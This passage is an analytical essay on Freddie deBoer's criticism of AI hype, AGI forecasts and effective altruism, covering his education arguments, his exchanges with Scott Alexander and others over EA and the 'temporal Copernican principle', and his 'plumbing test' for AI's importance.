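# Freddie deBoer's criticism of AI hype, AGI forecasts and effective altruism

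## Freddie deBoer, his work on writing and education, and the people he argues with

Freddie deBoer (born 1981) is an American essayist who writes about education, the media, the political left and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He is a Marxist with a doctorate in English, and he makes his living mainly from a Substack newsletter. He thinks people greatly exaggerate the importance of current AI, and that forecasts of an imminent AI revolution reflect a wish to be delivered from ordinary life. He has also called the charitable movement effective altruism a "shell game" and denied that AI chatbots reason. In 2026 he offered to bet that the US economy would stay normal.

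The technology in question is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that its makers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and do tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most familiar example. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer describes the models more coolly, as returning strings "algorithmically likely to satisfy written prompts". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary widely among forecasters.

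"AI doom" is the belief that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. It is no longer a fringe belief in the AI industry. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, recounts how Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, saying that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of such an outcome by the end of the decade. Other researchers at both companies publicly agreed. Merchant does not share this belief, and neither does deBoer, who calls both doomsayers and enthusiasts "AI maximalists", meaning people who expect AI to transform human life soon, for good or ill.

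### A career in grading

DeBoer writes in *Where am I?* that he started a blog at a public library in 2008. He trained in the teaching and testing of writing, earning a master's degree in writing and rhetoric at the University of Rhode Island and then a PhD at Purdue University, where he worked on writing assessment, educational measurement and standardized tests. His 2015 dissertation was about the CLA+, a test meant to measure what students learn at college.

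In a guide to his education writing, deBoer describes rating a test of spoken English at Purdue and then building a system for scoring first-year composition essays, for which he wrote the prompts and rubrics, trained the raters and analysed the results. He spent four years as Assessment Manager at Brooklyn College, part of the City University of New York, which eventually fired him. He has also taught more than a dozen sections of freshman composition and worked for 18 months in a public school district. Few people who write about AI for a general audience have spent so long assessing student writing and whether courses improve it.

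His first book, *The Cult of Smart* (All Points Books, 2020), attacks the idea that schooling can make everyone succeed. *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement* (Simon & Schuster, 2023) criticizes, from the left, people and institutions that took advantage of Black Lives Matter. He published a novel, *The Mind Reels* (Coffee House Press), in 2025, and *All in Your Head* (Simon & Schuster) in 2026. His newsletter had more than 66,000 subscribers by December 2025.

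His Marxism is unusual. Reason's *Freddie deBoer* introduces him as a third-generation Marxist who thinks individuals differ innately, and he says Marxism has little application to present-day politics. In his writing on education, it leads him to conclude that the state should guarantee a decent life to people who are worse at school through no fault of their own.

### Why he doubts that schools can be fixed

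DeBoer's argument depends on a distinction between absolute and relative learning. A driving test measures a learner against a fixed standard, so in principle everyone can pass, while the SAT, the US college admissions test, matters to applicants because it ranks them against each other. He accepts that schools produce absolute learning all the time, but denies that they can reliably move students up or down the ranking. He also points out that colleges and employers reward people by rank.

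*Education Doesn't Work 3.0* (2025), deBoer's longest statement of the argument, makes three claims, in decreasing order of his confidence: students settle into a performance band early and mostly stay there, this suggests some innate academic potential, and the most likely source of that potential is genes. He cites a meta-analysis of 363 longitudinal studies, with more than 740,000 participants, that found students' rank order highly stable over time. He also uses the image of a treadmill to describe how students can improve without catching up. Between 1990 and 2017, the average mathematics score of Black fourth-graders on the main national assessment rose from 188 to 223, a large gain, but the gap with white students persisted because white students had improved too. Critics focus on the genetic claim. DeBoer wrote in the first version of the essay, *Education Doesn't Work*, that he would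 give it less emphasis if he could write his book again.

In a short, scornful passage on educational technology, deBoer calls it a "notorious graveyard" of initiatives. Los Angeles spent $1.2 billion on iPads for its students, a programme that ended in ethics investigations and the superintendent's resignation. Randomized trials that gave desktop computers to American students and laptops to students in poorer countries found no measurable effect on learning. In Peru, long-term follow-ups found that the children with laptops were less likely to finish school on time.

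The political scientist Vladimir Kogan wrote the most thorough reply, in Education Next's *Debunking deBoer's Education Reform Pessimism* (2025). Kogan grants that reformers have overpromised and that test-score gains often fade, but he argues that the ranking of students is less rigid than deBoer says. When national scores rose in the 1990s and early 2000s, the weakest students gained most, and over the past decade they account for almost all of the decline. Kogan also cites the economist Caroline Hoxby's study of New York charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run and admit students by lottery. Hoxby found that attending one from kindergarten to eighth grade closed 86% of the mathematics gap between Harlem and the rich suburb of Scarsdale. DeBoer distrusts charter results because schools can quietly push out weak students and because families who enter lotteries are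 unusually motivated. Comparing lottery winners with lottery losers addresses the difference in motivation, since both groups entered. It helps less with the loss of weak students, unless researchers keep counting those who leave.

Kogan also points out that deBoer came close to a concession. In a dispute over reading scores in Mississippi and Louisiana, deBoer wrote that phonics teaching helps the weakest readers most, which, if true, means that at least one intervention narrows gaps.

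### From tablets to AI tutors

DeBoer had applied this argument to AI by May 2024. *At the Other End of Your Educational Technology There's a Student's Brain* responded to a New Yorker profile of the founder of Duolingo, the language-learning app, and to a wave of start-ups promising that AI would solve the education crisis. He had heard such promises before from people who stood to profit, relayed by reporters who did not know the research. He thought the decisive factor was the child using the product, and AI did not change that. He wrote that most people "aren't self-motivated autodidacts and never will be" and that children given tablets will play games.

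Quoting the psychologist Douglas Detterman, deBoer attributed about 10% of the variation in school achievement to schools and teachers, and the other 90% to characteristics of the students. Since human teachers already supply some of that 10%, he estimated that the improvement from replacing them with AI could only be in the low single digits.

This step does not work. A share of variance is a squared quantity, so if schools account for 10% of the variance in achievement, the standard deviation of their contribution is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32 standard deviations of achievement. If this effect is causal, a student at the 50th percentile who moved from an average school to one that was one standard deviation better would rise to about the 62nd. That gain is modest but not negligible. The 10% also describes differences among existing schools, so it doesn't limit what a kind of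 teaching that none of them offers could achieve. Kogan illustrates the general point with height, which is highly heritable even though North Koreans are on average several inches shorter than South Koreans.

DeBoer himself reports in his guide that American students born in 2007 did 0.95 standard deviations better in mathematics than those born in 1957. He credits better living conditions more than better teaching, and he may well be right, but the rise still shows that a population can learn far more while its rank order barely moves. His argument therefore gives a decent reason to doubt that AI tutors will close gaps, but to doubt that they can teach everybody more, he has to rely on the track record of classroom technology.

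So far, that record mostly supports him. Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024) reports that Bill Gates predicted in April 2023 that within 18 months AI would be "as good a tutor as any human could be". Sal Khan, whose organization Khan Academy sells schools a chatbot called Khanmigo, expected perhaps the biggest transformation education has ever seen. A September 2026 opinion piece in Education Week listed Khanmigo among the products that had failed to have the dramatic impact their makers hoped for. The writer argued that they failed because most people prefer to learn with others, which better software will not change. The Argument reports that in a large study of Khan Academy's online learning program, which is not an LLM, typical use raised mathematics scores by 0.03 standard deviations, or about one percentile point for an average student.

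Controlled studies look very different. Ed Post, which campaigns for AI in schools, cites a 2025 Harvard study in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more than twice as much in the same time as students in a good active-learning class. It also cites meta-analyses of intelligent tutoring systems, which long predate LLMs, with effects large enough to lift a median student to the 75th percentile. DeBoer has written that researchers have not yet meaningfully studied, at the necessary scale, whether AI can teach well. A trial at one university does not reach that scale, but it makes it hard to argue that the software cannot teach.

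The same general idea yields 25 percentile points in one setting and one point in another, probably because trial participants use the tutor as its designers intended and most schoolchildren at home or at the back of a classroom do not. Students at a university as selective as Harvard are also about as close to self-motivated autodidacts as any large group gets. If that is the explanation, deBoer was right about the students but too quick to dismiss the tutor. AI companies say they are selling cheap individual tutoring, and deBoer himself cites an effect of 0.4 standard deviations for individual tutoring by humans, as Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten review of *The Cult of Smart*.

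### Machine-written prose

DeBoer does not use LLMs in his own work, and he has little patience with writers who use ChatGPT to write for them and still call it writing. In his 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he joked that AI systems are mainly a source of "B- essays for lazy college students" and logos for fantasy football teams. He has experience with grading, having trained essay raters, but his remark was about the models of 2024.

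DeBoer is blunter about poetry. He disputes "100%" that AI poems are any good, and adds that they aren't creative because the process derives entirely from human poems. The first objection is a critic's judgement, and he offers no examples to support it. The second needs another premise, because human poets also learn by imitation. He would presumably say that a person brings a life and a mind to what they have read, and that an LLM has neither. His complaint about poetry would then depend on his larger view of what these systems are.

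His evidence about students is second-hand. Teacher friends tell him that they constantly detect ChatGPT in essays because it makes up sources when students ask for one to support a claim. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, republished from n+1, similarly describes teachers whose students' weekly papers have become "suspiciously competent", apart from the occasional citation of a book that does not exist. Invented references are a poor guide to how much students use AI, since they reveal it only when a student has not checked the sources.

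Ben Prytherch, a statistics professor who spoke to 404 Media, calls student use of AI "rampant" though not ubiquitous, and admits to never knowing for certain who has used it. Prytherch now has students write their essays in class and treats them like midterm exams, which means more grading. This is only one professor's account, but it describes a change in the work deBoer used to do for a living, and it fits awkwardly with his view that LLMs have changed little that people can see around them.

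### Rationalists, effective altruists and Scott Alexander

Most of deBoer's opponents on AI belong to, or write for, two overlapping communities. One is the rationalists, who grew up around the website LessWrong and the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. They study how to reason well, often with explicit probabilities, and many have worried about dangerous AI since long before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

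Effective altruists (EAs) use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Some buy bed nets to prevent malaria, and others work on the welfare of farmed animals. Others try to prevent human extinction, including from AI, often citing longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly. Many people are both EAs and rationalists, though one can be either without the other.

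Alexander has ties to both. He is a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. He and deBoer have read each other for years. DeBoer quotes him in the introduction to *The Cult of Smart*, and Alexander opened his Astral Codex Ten review of the book by saying that he disagreed with deBoer about everything, so naturally he was a big fan.

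That was an exaggeration. Alexander accepted the book's two main theses, that intelligence is mostly innate and that it doesn't measure human worth, but he objected to what deBoer inferred from them. He wrote that deBoer switches between saying that education cannot be improved and saying that it cannot be improved without limit. He also argued that deBoer attacks meritocracy as if it rewarded virtue, when it only requires patients to prefer a surgeon who did well in medical school.

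Another rationalist blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, was less patient with the later work. In *Childhood and Education #14*, he responded to the thesis that education cannot close academic gaps by asking, in effect, whether it was ever supposed to. He added that people who treat schooling as a contest for rank should admit that this gives them a reason to stop children from learning. DeBoer has said half-seriously that the surest way to close the gaps would be to ban the best students from school, but he meant this as an argument against caring so much about gaps.

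## 2022 to 2023: the argument that effective altruism is a "shell game"

DeBoer first criticized effective altruism in 2022, while the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism. In *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem*, deBoer called himself more sympathetic than critical towards effective altruists (EAs) and rationalists, and said EAs had taught him a great deal about nonprofits. But the way EAs described themselves annoyed him. He wrote that everyone who has ever wanted to do good has wanted to do it well, and that Buddhists have long studied how people can follow the Buddha's teachings to the letter and still go wrong. He thought EAs had a list of positions on what works and what matters, which they presented as a method.

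DeBoer found some of those positions obvious and the interesting ones mad. Within ten minutes of first searching for EA, he was reading an argument for exterminating predators to spare their prey. He blamed a social scene that rewards people for startling each other, but he expected EA to grow out of it. He wrote that the real work of left-wing organizing is tasks like renting portable toilets for a demonstration, and that EA would get to its own real work when its members stopped being so edgy.

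A commenter under the essay pointed out that GiveWell, the charity evaluator most closely tied to EA, was directing about $500 million a year, mostly to deworming, malaria nets and cash grants. The commenter guessed that nobody had spent even $500,000 in total on discussing predator eradication. Even if that guess is badly wrong, the point stands that deBoer was describing what EAs talk about rather than what they pay for.

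American Dreaming's *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* similarly distinguished the online community from the thousands of people who set up a monthly donation to a malaria charity and then moved on. It also denied that the core idea is obvious, arguing that most people find it strange that a stranger 5,000 miles away might benefit more from $50 than the local children's hospital.

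DeBoer's second essay of 2022, "My Brief Brief Against Utilitarianism", attacked the moral theory behind much of EA. As American Dreaming recounts it, his main example was the rape of a woman in a persistent vegetative state. DeBoer argued that because she feels nothing and her attacker gets pleasure, a consistent utilitarian must approve, and a guard who saw the crime would have no grounds to intervene. American Dreaming answered that a community that knowingly tolerated such abuse would suffer for it. It added that every moral theory breaks down somewhere, so a critic has to show that utilitarianism goes wrong more often than its rivals.

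That defends utilitarianism as a rough guide, but not as the whole truth about morality. In *What the Utilitarian Cannot Think*, the philosopher Nelson (2015) gives a version of the objection that is harder to answer. Nelson grants that a utilitarian can call an appalling act impermissible and even vicious, but argues that the utilitarian cannot say the agent wronged the victim, because the theory treats moral offences as offences against total well-being. Adding up the harm to the community doesn't answer this objection.

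### The dilemma

In late November 2023 deBoer rewrote his case from scratch as *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. A shell game is a swindle in which the operator shuffles a pea between shells so that the player never finds it. DeBoer argued that if effective altruism (EA) means doing good effectively, everyone who gives sincerely already does it, and the name adds nothing. If it means the ideas people find when they look closer, such as culling predators, debating the sentience of termites or worrying about apocalyptic AI, he thought EA was distinctive but wrong. He concluded that "that which is particular to EA isn't commendable", and would keep work such as providing malaria nets and clean water but drop the movement.

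DeBoer no longer expected EA to mature. He now thought its culture would always reward extreme ideas, so critics could fairly quote them as representative of the movement. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that the weirdos "are the movement" and would be the ones to steer it.

DeBoer offers little evidence that EAs actually swap one meaning for another, but others have found some. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, a hostile account of the movement's marketing, quotes a 2019 post in which MacAskill weighed two definitions of longtermism. Under the weaker definition, ensuring that the long-run future goes well is a particular concern, while under the stronger one, long-run outcomes should be our greatest concern. MacAskill thought the stronger view was probably right, but came to prefer the weaker definition because it appealed to the public and to policymakers. He explained this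 openly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which is evidence against deliberate deception. Still, a reader who accepted the weaker definition could end up supporting a movement whose leaders held the stronger one.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a related problem about evidence. GiveWell recommends a charity only when it has good evidence that the charity is effective, and work on extinction risk from AI cannot supply that kind of evidence. It would be unfair to infer that such work is useless, and GiveWell doesn't say that of the charities it declines to recommend.

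 But donors who trust EA because of GiveWell's standards should know that those standards do not extend to AI.

### Utilitarianism and the unknowable future

DeBoer also calls EA a "Trojan horse for utilitarianism" and adds two more counterexamples, in which a utilitarian must give bread to two starving strangers rather than to their own starving child, and must lie in court against an innocent man to stop a destructive riot. Bentham's Bulldog (2023) replied in *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, an EA Forum post, that EA requires only the belief that helping others is important and that helping more is better. This seems right about most of what EAs do, since someone can compare malaria charities by their results without thinking that results justify lying in court.

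Another of deBoer's objections comes from the philosopher James Lenman. Utilitarians tell us to choose the act with the best total consequences, but an act's effects continue until the end of the universe, and we know almost nothing about most of them. Lenman concludes that the theory gives no guidance. The objection doesn't undermine donations for malaria nets, since a donor who wants to stop a child dying needs to know only whether the net will help. It is a much bigger problem for longtermists, who care about the effects that Lenman thinks we cannot foresee. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people in the third century would have done wrong to cause human extinction for a temporary benefit. This suggests that at least one kind of long-run effect is clear enough to count, though it is harder to know which grants make extinction less likely than to know that extinction would be bad.

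DeBoer borrows a more mathematical objection from the blogger Sam Atis, who argues that people who always maximize expected utility will accept risks that eventually destroy everything. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling all the good in the world and a 49% chance of wiping it out. The expected result is 1.02 times the starting amount, so a strict maximizer accepts the bet every time it is offered. After ten rounds, the expected total has grown by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. This is a serious problem for the theory, but not for someone deciding where to donate a tenth of their salary.

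DeBoer's last philosophical point weakens his own dilemma. He says people cannot agree on how to do the most good because they have never agreed on what the good is. If so, sincere givers do not all mean the same thing by "do the most good", and a group that settles on one meaning has said something definite. For example, he says some EAs would defund public libraries to buy mosquito nets, and that one can at least have "a meaningful argument about values" with them. Their position is neither universal nor crazy, so it fits neither half of the dilemma.

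Some other critics of EA would also reject his claim that its general aim is banal. In *Debate about Effective Altruism*, Crary (2024) thinks people should abandon EA, but describes its method as highly technical and far from common sense because it relies on randomized trials and the metrics of welfare economics.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the $10 million book

Sam Bankman-Fried had set out to get rich so he could give the money away. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. According to Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, the collapse wiped out 94% of his estimated $15 billion fortune, and in March 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud and ordered him to pay $11 billion. Lawfare reports that his charitable Future Fund, which MacAskill helped to lead, had given $160 million to organizations aligned with EA causes in 2022, including $33 million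 to groups connected to MacAskill.

DeBoer says that his critique doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried, and that grifters can hijack any movement. But he claims that EA's way of recruiting is "tailor-made for producing them". He argues that it attracts people who want to be famous for saving the world, when most of the work of helping people is dull.

The history of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, supports a somewhat different account. Its only initial investors were EAs, and so were his first hires, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which draws on Michael Lewis's book about him. Cryptocurrency is easy to steal, so he needed people he could trust. EA therefore gave him capital and loyal staff, which help a fraud more than a supply of would-be celebrities does. One case also cannot show that EA produces more fraudsters than other movements with rich donors.

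Bentham's Bulldog argues that the affair no more discredits EA than a fraudster's gift of stolen money would discredit the Red Cross. The comparison is too kind to EA, because 80,000 Hours, the careers organization MacAskill co-founded, centered its early publicity on advising young people to seek lucrative jobs so that they could donate more, which the Red Cross does not do. A commenter on the EA Forum similarly argued that EAs underrate their part in encouraging Bankman-Fried.

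DeBoer's most specific accusation is that MacAskill spent $10 million promoting his book. The figure goes back to Émile Torres, who mentioned a promotional budget of roughly that size in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022). Elsewhere Torres attributed it to an unnamed person with direct knowledge, and claimed only that MacAskill's team had suggested $10 million as a maximum. The same person said one publicity firm was charging $12,000 a month. At that rate, spending $10 million in six months would take about 139 firms, though some of the money could have gone to advertising.

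There certainly was an organized campaign, as Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future* that EA leaders asked everyone to order the book in advance. But deBoer presented a reported upper limit as the amount spent, and cited no source. If the $10 million figure were right, his remark about mosquito nets would be a serious criticism, because that sum would save about 2,000 lives at GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per death prevented.

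### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He defined EA by three steps that most generous people would not complete. By his definition, effective altruists give away a fixed share of their income, traditionally 10%, or work for a charity. They think hard about which charities do the most good, preferably with some arithmetic, as an investor would before buying a stock. And they actually do these things, instead of writing essays that call them obvious. Alexander guessed that fewer than a tenth of people pass each step, which multiplies out to fewer than 1 in 1,000 passing all three.

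The numbers are imprecise. He describes the last group as a share of those who would "hypothetically endorse" the first two steps, but he has just counted people who carry them out, so he may be filtering for action twice. Counting only the first two steps gives fewer than 1 in 100. Either figure would be enough for his purposes, because deBoer's argument requires the practice to be common, and deBoer shows only that the sentiment is common.

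Alexander also says that belonging to a movement helps him give. He probably wouldn't give much without the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate 10% of one's income, because there is always something else to spend the money on. Each year he means to research charities himself, remembers on December 27th that he hasn't, and gives to whichever one GiveWell ranks first. He compares EA to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many alcoholics want to quit but only some join a group that makes quitting easier. He concedes that churches and political groups have similar tools.

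This is his best argument, because it explains how a commonplace belief can support an unusual organization. Everyone wants to end homelessness, he notes, but few people run shelters. But it doesn't explain why the pledge should come with worries about AI. Alexander's answer is that the few people who reason carefully about causes tend to end up caring about both. Sam Atis, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, similarly says that anyone weird enough to give a large part of their income to strangers abroad might also be weird enough to consider helping wild animals or people who don't yet exist. That may be true of people who found charities, but the monthly donors American Dreaming describes seem to give to strangers abroad without taking up the other causes.

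### Would the nets have arrived anyway?

The day before, in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Alexander had estimated that EA had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, estimated that it had prevented 185,000 deaths. Alexander added about 20,000 lives a year for several years of grants to another charity, Malaria Consortium, and rounded the total down. He estimated that EA was by then saving 50,000 lives a year. By his count, ending American gun deaths, curing AIDS and melanoma in the United States, and preventing a 9/11-scale attack every year would together save 44,000.

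DeBoer agrees that malaria prevention is good, but he thinks the people doing it would carry on without EA. Alexander's total of lives saved can't refute that, because it doesn't subtract the lives the same donors would have saved anyway. In a more useful footnote, Alexander notes that the Against Malaria Foundation was taking in about $100 million a year, about $90 million of it through GiveWell. Some GiveWell donors would surely have found the charity by themselves, but if everyone who gives sincerely were already looking for the most effective charities, much more than a tenth of its income should have come from other donors.

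Funding is also a fairer measure of how odd EA is. Bentham's Bulldog says about half of EA's funding goes to global health and around a third to longtermist causes. The predator schemes are therefore unrepresentative, but deBoer is right that longtermism is a large part of the movement. Alexander's list of EA's achievements includes helping to found Anthropic and developing the training method behind ChatGPT, which uses human ratings to shape a model's answers. Someone who fears advanced AI might well count both as harms.

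### Does the argument condemn every movement?

Alexander objected that any movement looks bad once a critic removes the parts everyone agrees with, because only the controversial parts remain. This is a fair reply to deBoer's wording. Socialists want less poverty, as most people do, and they also want public ownership of industry, which many people hate. DeBoer's own politics would be a shell game by the same reasoning. But he cites public ownership in the essay as an idea with real content, "whether right or wrong", so he evidently doesn't think controversy makes an idea worthless.

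DeBoer could answer that he rejects EA's distinctive ideas because they are bad, not because they are unpopular. That would fix the logic of his argument, since the early abolitionists had a distinctive idea that was right. But he would then have to show that each distinctive idea is wrong, and against longtermism he offers mostly ridicule, apart from Lenman's argument. A few days before deBoer's essay appeared, *In defence of effective altruism* (2023), by the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, defended the idea of giving poor people what they most need, usually money, without defending the movement. This is close to what deBoer recommends, and it doesn't require believing that the idea is empty.

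Of deBoer's examples, AI risk has aged worst. Even in 2023 the worry was less eccentric than he implied, since Alexander could list the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who took it seriously. By November 2026 heads of government were discussing it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, contains Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This doesn't show that the fear is correct, only that it is no longer confined to a subculture. The change also exposes a flaw in deBoer's dilemma. When few people shared the worry, he could count it against EA as a weird obsession, and now that many do, he could say that it isn't particular to EA, so the movement would fail his test at both stages even if it had been early and right.

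## 2024 to 2025: the arguments against expecting an AI revolution

AI was a side issue in deBoer's quarrel with effective altruism, but in September 2024 he challenged the broader belief that AI will soon transform human life. He began with an argument from probability. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that humans have no privileged place in the universe. DeBoer proposed a temporal version, in which commentators assume they do not live in an especially important period of human history. His main target was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but he also criticized Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Yudkowsky and Alexander, among others.

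Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer assumes they will last another 50,000. A lucky person lives for 100 of those 300,000 years, which he gives as 0.33%. He asks how likely it is that this lifetime overlaps with the most important period of all. The correct figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000, so he overstates the share tenfold and makes his argument look weaker than it is. He accepts that people could live in a special time, but says this would be an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence.

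The calculation assumes that every century is equally likely to be the important one, but the same essay contains a good reason to doubt this. DeBoer thinks the inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, modern sanitation and flight, mattered immensely more than anything since. Those 140 years are 0.047% of his 300,000 years. Someone who had applied his principle in 1850 would have dismissed the changes he most admires.

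### Years, people or progress

As an initial sanity check, Alexander (2024) argued in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. DeBoer was alive then, which would be a strange coincidence if dangers were equally likely in every century.

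Alexander then argued that the odds of an event happening in a given lifetime depend on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes don't depend on human activity, so deBoer's figure is right for them. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone, so the chance of being alive at the same time as that person depends on population, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. DeBoer had cited the same 7% to show how small the share is. For inventions, Alexander thinks the right measure is technological and economic progress.

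World output roughly tripled during deBoer's life, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year, so two-thirds of all absolute growth happened in that time. But by this measure, a tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 counts for more than an agricultural revolution that raises one from 10 to 100. Alexander therefore uses logarithms, which count equal percentage gains equally, and finds that about 20% of growth happened in deBoer's lifetime. He does a similar calculation for total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, and gets about 15%, estimated by eye from a paper. He takes 15% as his prior probability, before looking at specific evidence, that the greatest single advance so far fell in deBoer's lifetime.

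To get a forecast, he borrows the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two of those, so he doubles 15% to get about 30%. Doubling the other two figures in the same way shows how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Big changes come at a steady rate per | Share in one lifetime | Chance of a change like agriculture or industry |
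|---|---|---|
| year | 0.033% | 0.07% |
| person | 7% | 14% |
| unit of progress | 15% | 30% |

Progress seems the best measure of the three, because inventions build on one another, but the 30% estimate is uncertain. A 20% share of logarithmic growth implies that the world economy started about 240 times smaller than it is now. If it started 40,000 times smaller, which would fit a few million foragers producing about $750 each a year, the share falls to about 10%. Alexander also infers a rate from only two events, and assumes that the next lifetime will bring as much progress as deBoer's has. A reasonable person could end up at 10% instead of 30%, which is still about 300 times deBoer's number.

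Some of Alexander's readers rejected the exercise in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One argued that no one is a random draw from history, since a person alive today could not have been born in the distant past or future. Another answered that treating one's own birth as random often works. For example, someone born at 11:30 in the morning who assumes that this is halfway through the day will estimate that days last 23 hours. The first replied that the estimate would be just as accurate if everyone were born at 11:30.

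The argument about AI doesn't depend on settling this, because both men agree that evidence can override a prior. Alexander notes that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but that a newborn who can see the Hollywood sign should disregard that number. A commenter under deBoer's essay observed that the accident rate per flight should not reassure passengers once a wing has come off. The prior determines how much evidence is needed. Raising the probability of a revolution from 0.033% to 50% takes evidence that is about 3,000 times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't, while raising it from 30% to 50% takes evidence that is 2.3 times as likely.

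Alexander concludes that people should stop treating a singularity as absurd, since its prior probability is no lower than the chance of being born in North America. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticizes a "nontrivial probability gambit" in defences of strong views about the future, and Alexander's argument may be open to the same criticism. A prior of 30% is a good answer to ridicule, but anyone who forecasts a revolution within a few years still needs evidence about AI.

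DeBoer mentioned the dispute the following year in *The Rage of the AI Guy* but did not address the calculation. He complained of "weird swipes" from Alexander in response to his own "gentle suggestion" that people should distrust the impulse to see their era as the most important. This claim about psychology is more defensible than the original claim about odds.

### MacAskill's more careful version

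In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020), whose book campaign deBoer had attacked, makes a much better case for modesty about the present. He examines the philosopher Derek Parfit's belief that the next few centuries are the most important in human history. MacAskill measures people's influence at a given time by how much good they can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it for later. If humanity settles other stars, a trillion trillion people might follow us. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about 3 for a randomized trial with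 a p-value of 0.05.

MacAskill also makes deBoer's psychological point more rigorously. Suppose someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards. A fair shuffle is equally unlikely to produce any particular order, but this one has an obvious alternative explanation, that nobody shuffled the pack. He calls such results "fishy". Similarly, when people conclude that they are among the most influential humans who will ever live, they are more likely to have made a mistake in their reasoning than to be right.

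Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill gets his tiny prior by assuming that humanity will have a vast future. People who call this century decisive usually do so because they fear humanity won't survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the probability that we are among the million most influential people still to live is at least 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion.

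MacAskill himself thinks rapid growth is the strongest reason to regard the present as unusual. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 quintillion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth at anything like the current rate must be temporary. His question also differs from deBoer's, because AI could transform the economy in the 2030s and still leave later generations with more influence than ours. His argument gives us reason to distrust grand claims about our place in history, but little reason to expect that technology will disappoint.

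### The plumbing test

In January 2025 deBoer shifted from arguing about odds to arguing from things people can see. The chip maker Nvidia had just lost almost $600 billion in market value after a Chinese start-up cheaply matched American models. In The Free Press, deBoer suggested that anyone who ranks AI above plumbing should try a month without plumbing, carrying water from a well and running a much higher risk of cholera and typhoid. In *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, a longer version of the essay, he predicted that life in ten years would be more or less the same, and that genetic engineering was more likely than AI to revolutionize it.

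The test is a good answer to people who say AI is already the greatest invention, since hardly anyone would give up clean water to keep ChatGPT. But it is a poor way to forecast, because it compares a two-year-old product with a technology that societies have had generations to build into their homes. DeBoer says plumbing dates back to antiquity but became widespread only around the 1920s.

He also asks what AI lets people do that they couldn't do by other means, as the airplane let them fly. His example of what AI offered instead was an Apple advertisement in which a lazy office worker uses AI to make a bad email sound professional. This standard is too strict, because saving labour on an old task can also matter a great deal. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer himself approvingly cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang's view that the washing machine had more economic impact than the internet,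 though people could already wash clothes without it.

That essay has better examples of visible change. Cars transformed the American landscape within a quarter-century of becoming a mass consumer product. Anyone on a hill above a town at night could see what electrification had done. A film from 2025, by contrast, looks much like one from 2015. "Show me!" he writes, a fair demand of anyone who claims the revolution has already happened. But ChatGPT won't have been out for a quarter-century until 2047, and deBoer concedes that LLMs are at an early stage and may yet change the world.

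His favourite precedent for disappointment is the Human Genome Project. Brilliant people were sure it would transform medicine, some futurists hoped it would end death, and the results were "notoriously underwhelming". This is a useful warning about timing, but the project also helped make possible the kind of technology deBoer expects most from. His essay opens by praising an article by Alexander on screening IVF embryos for desirable traits. DeBoer says such screening, which relies on the ability to read genomes, might prove to be a big deal.

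### A wish to be set free

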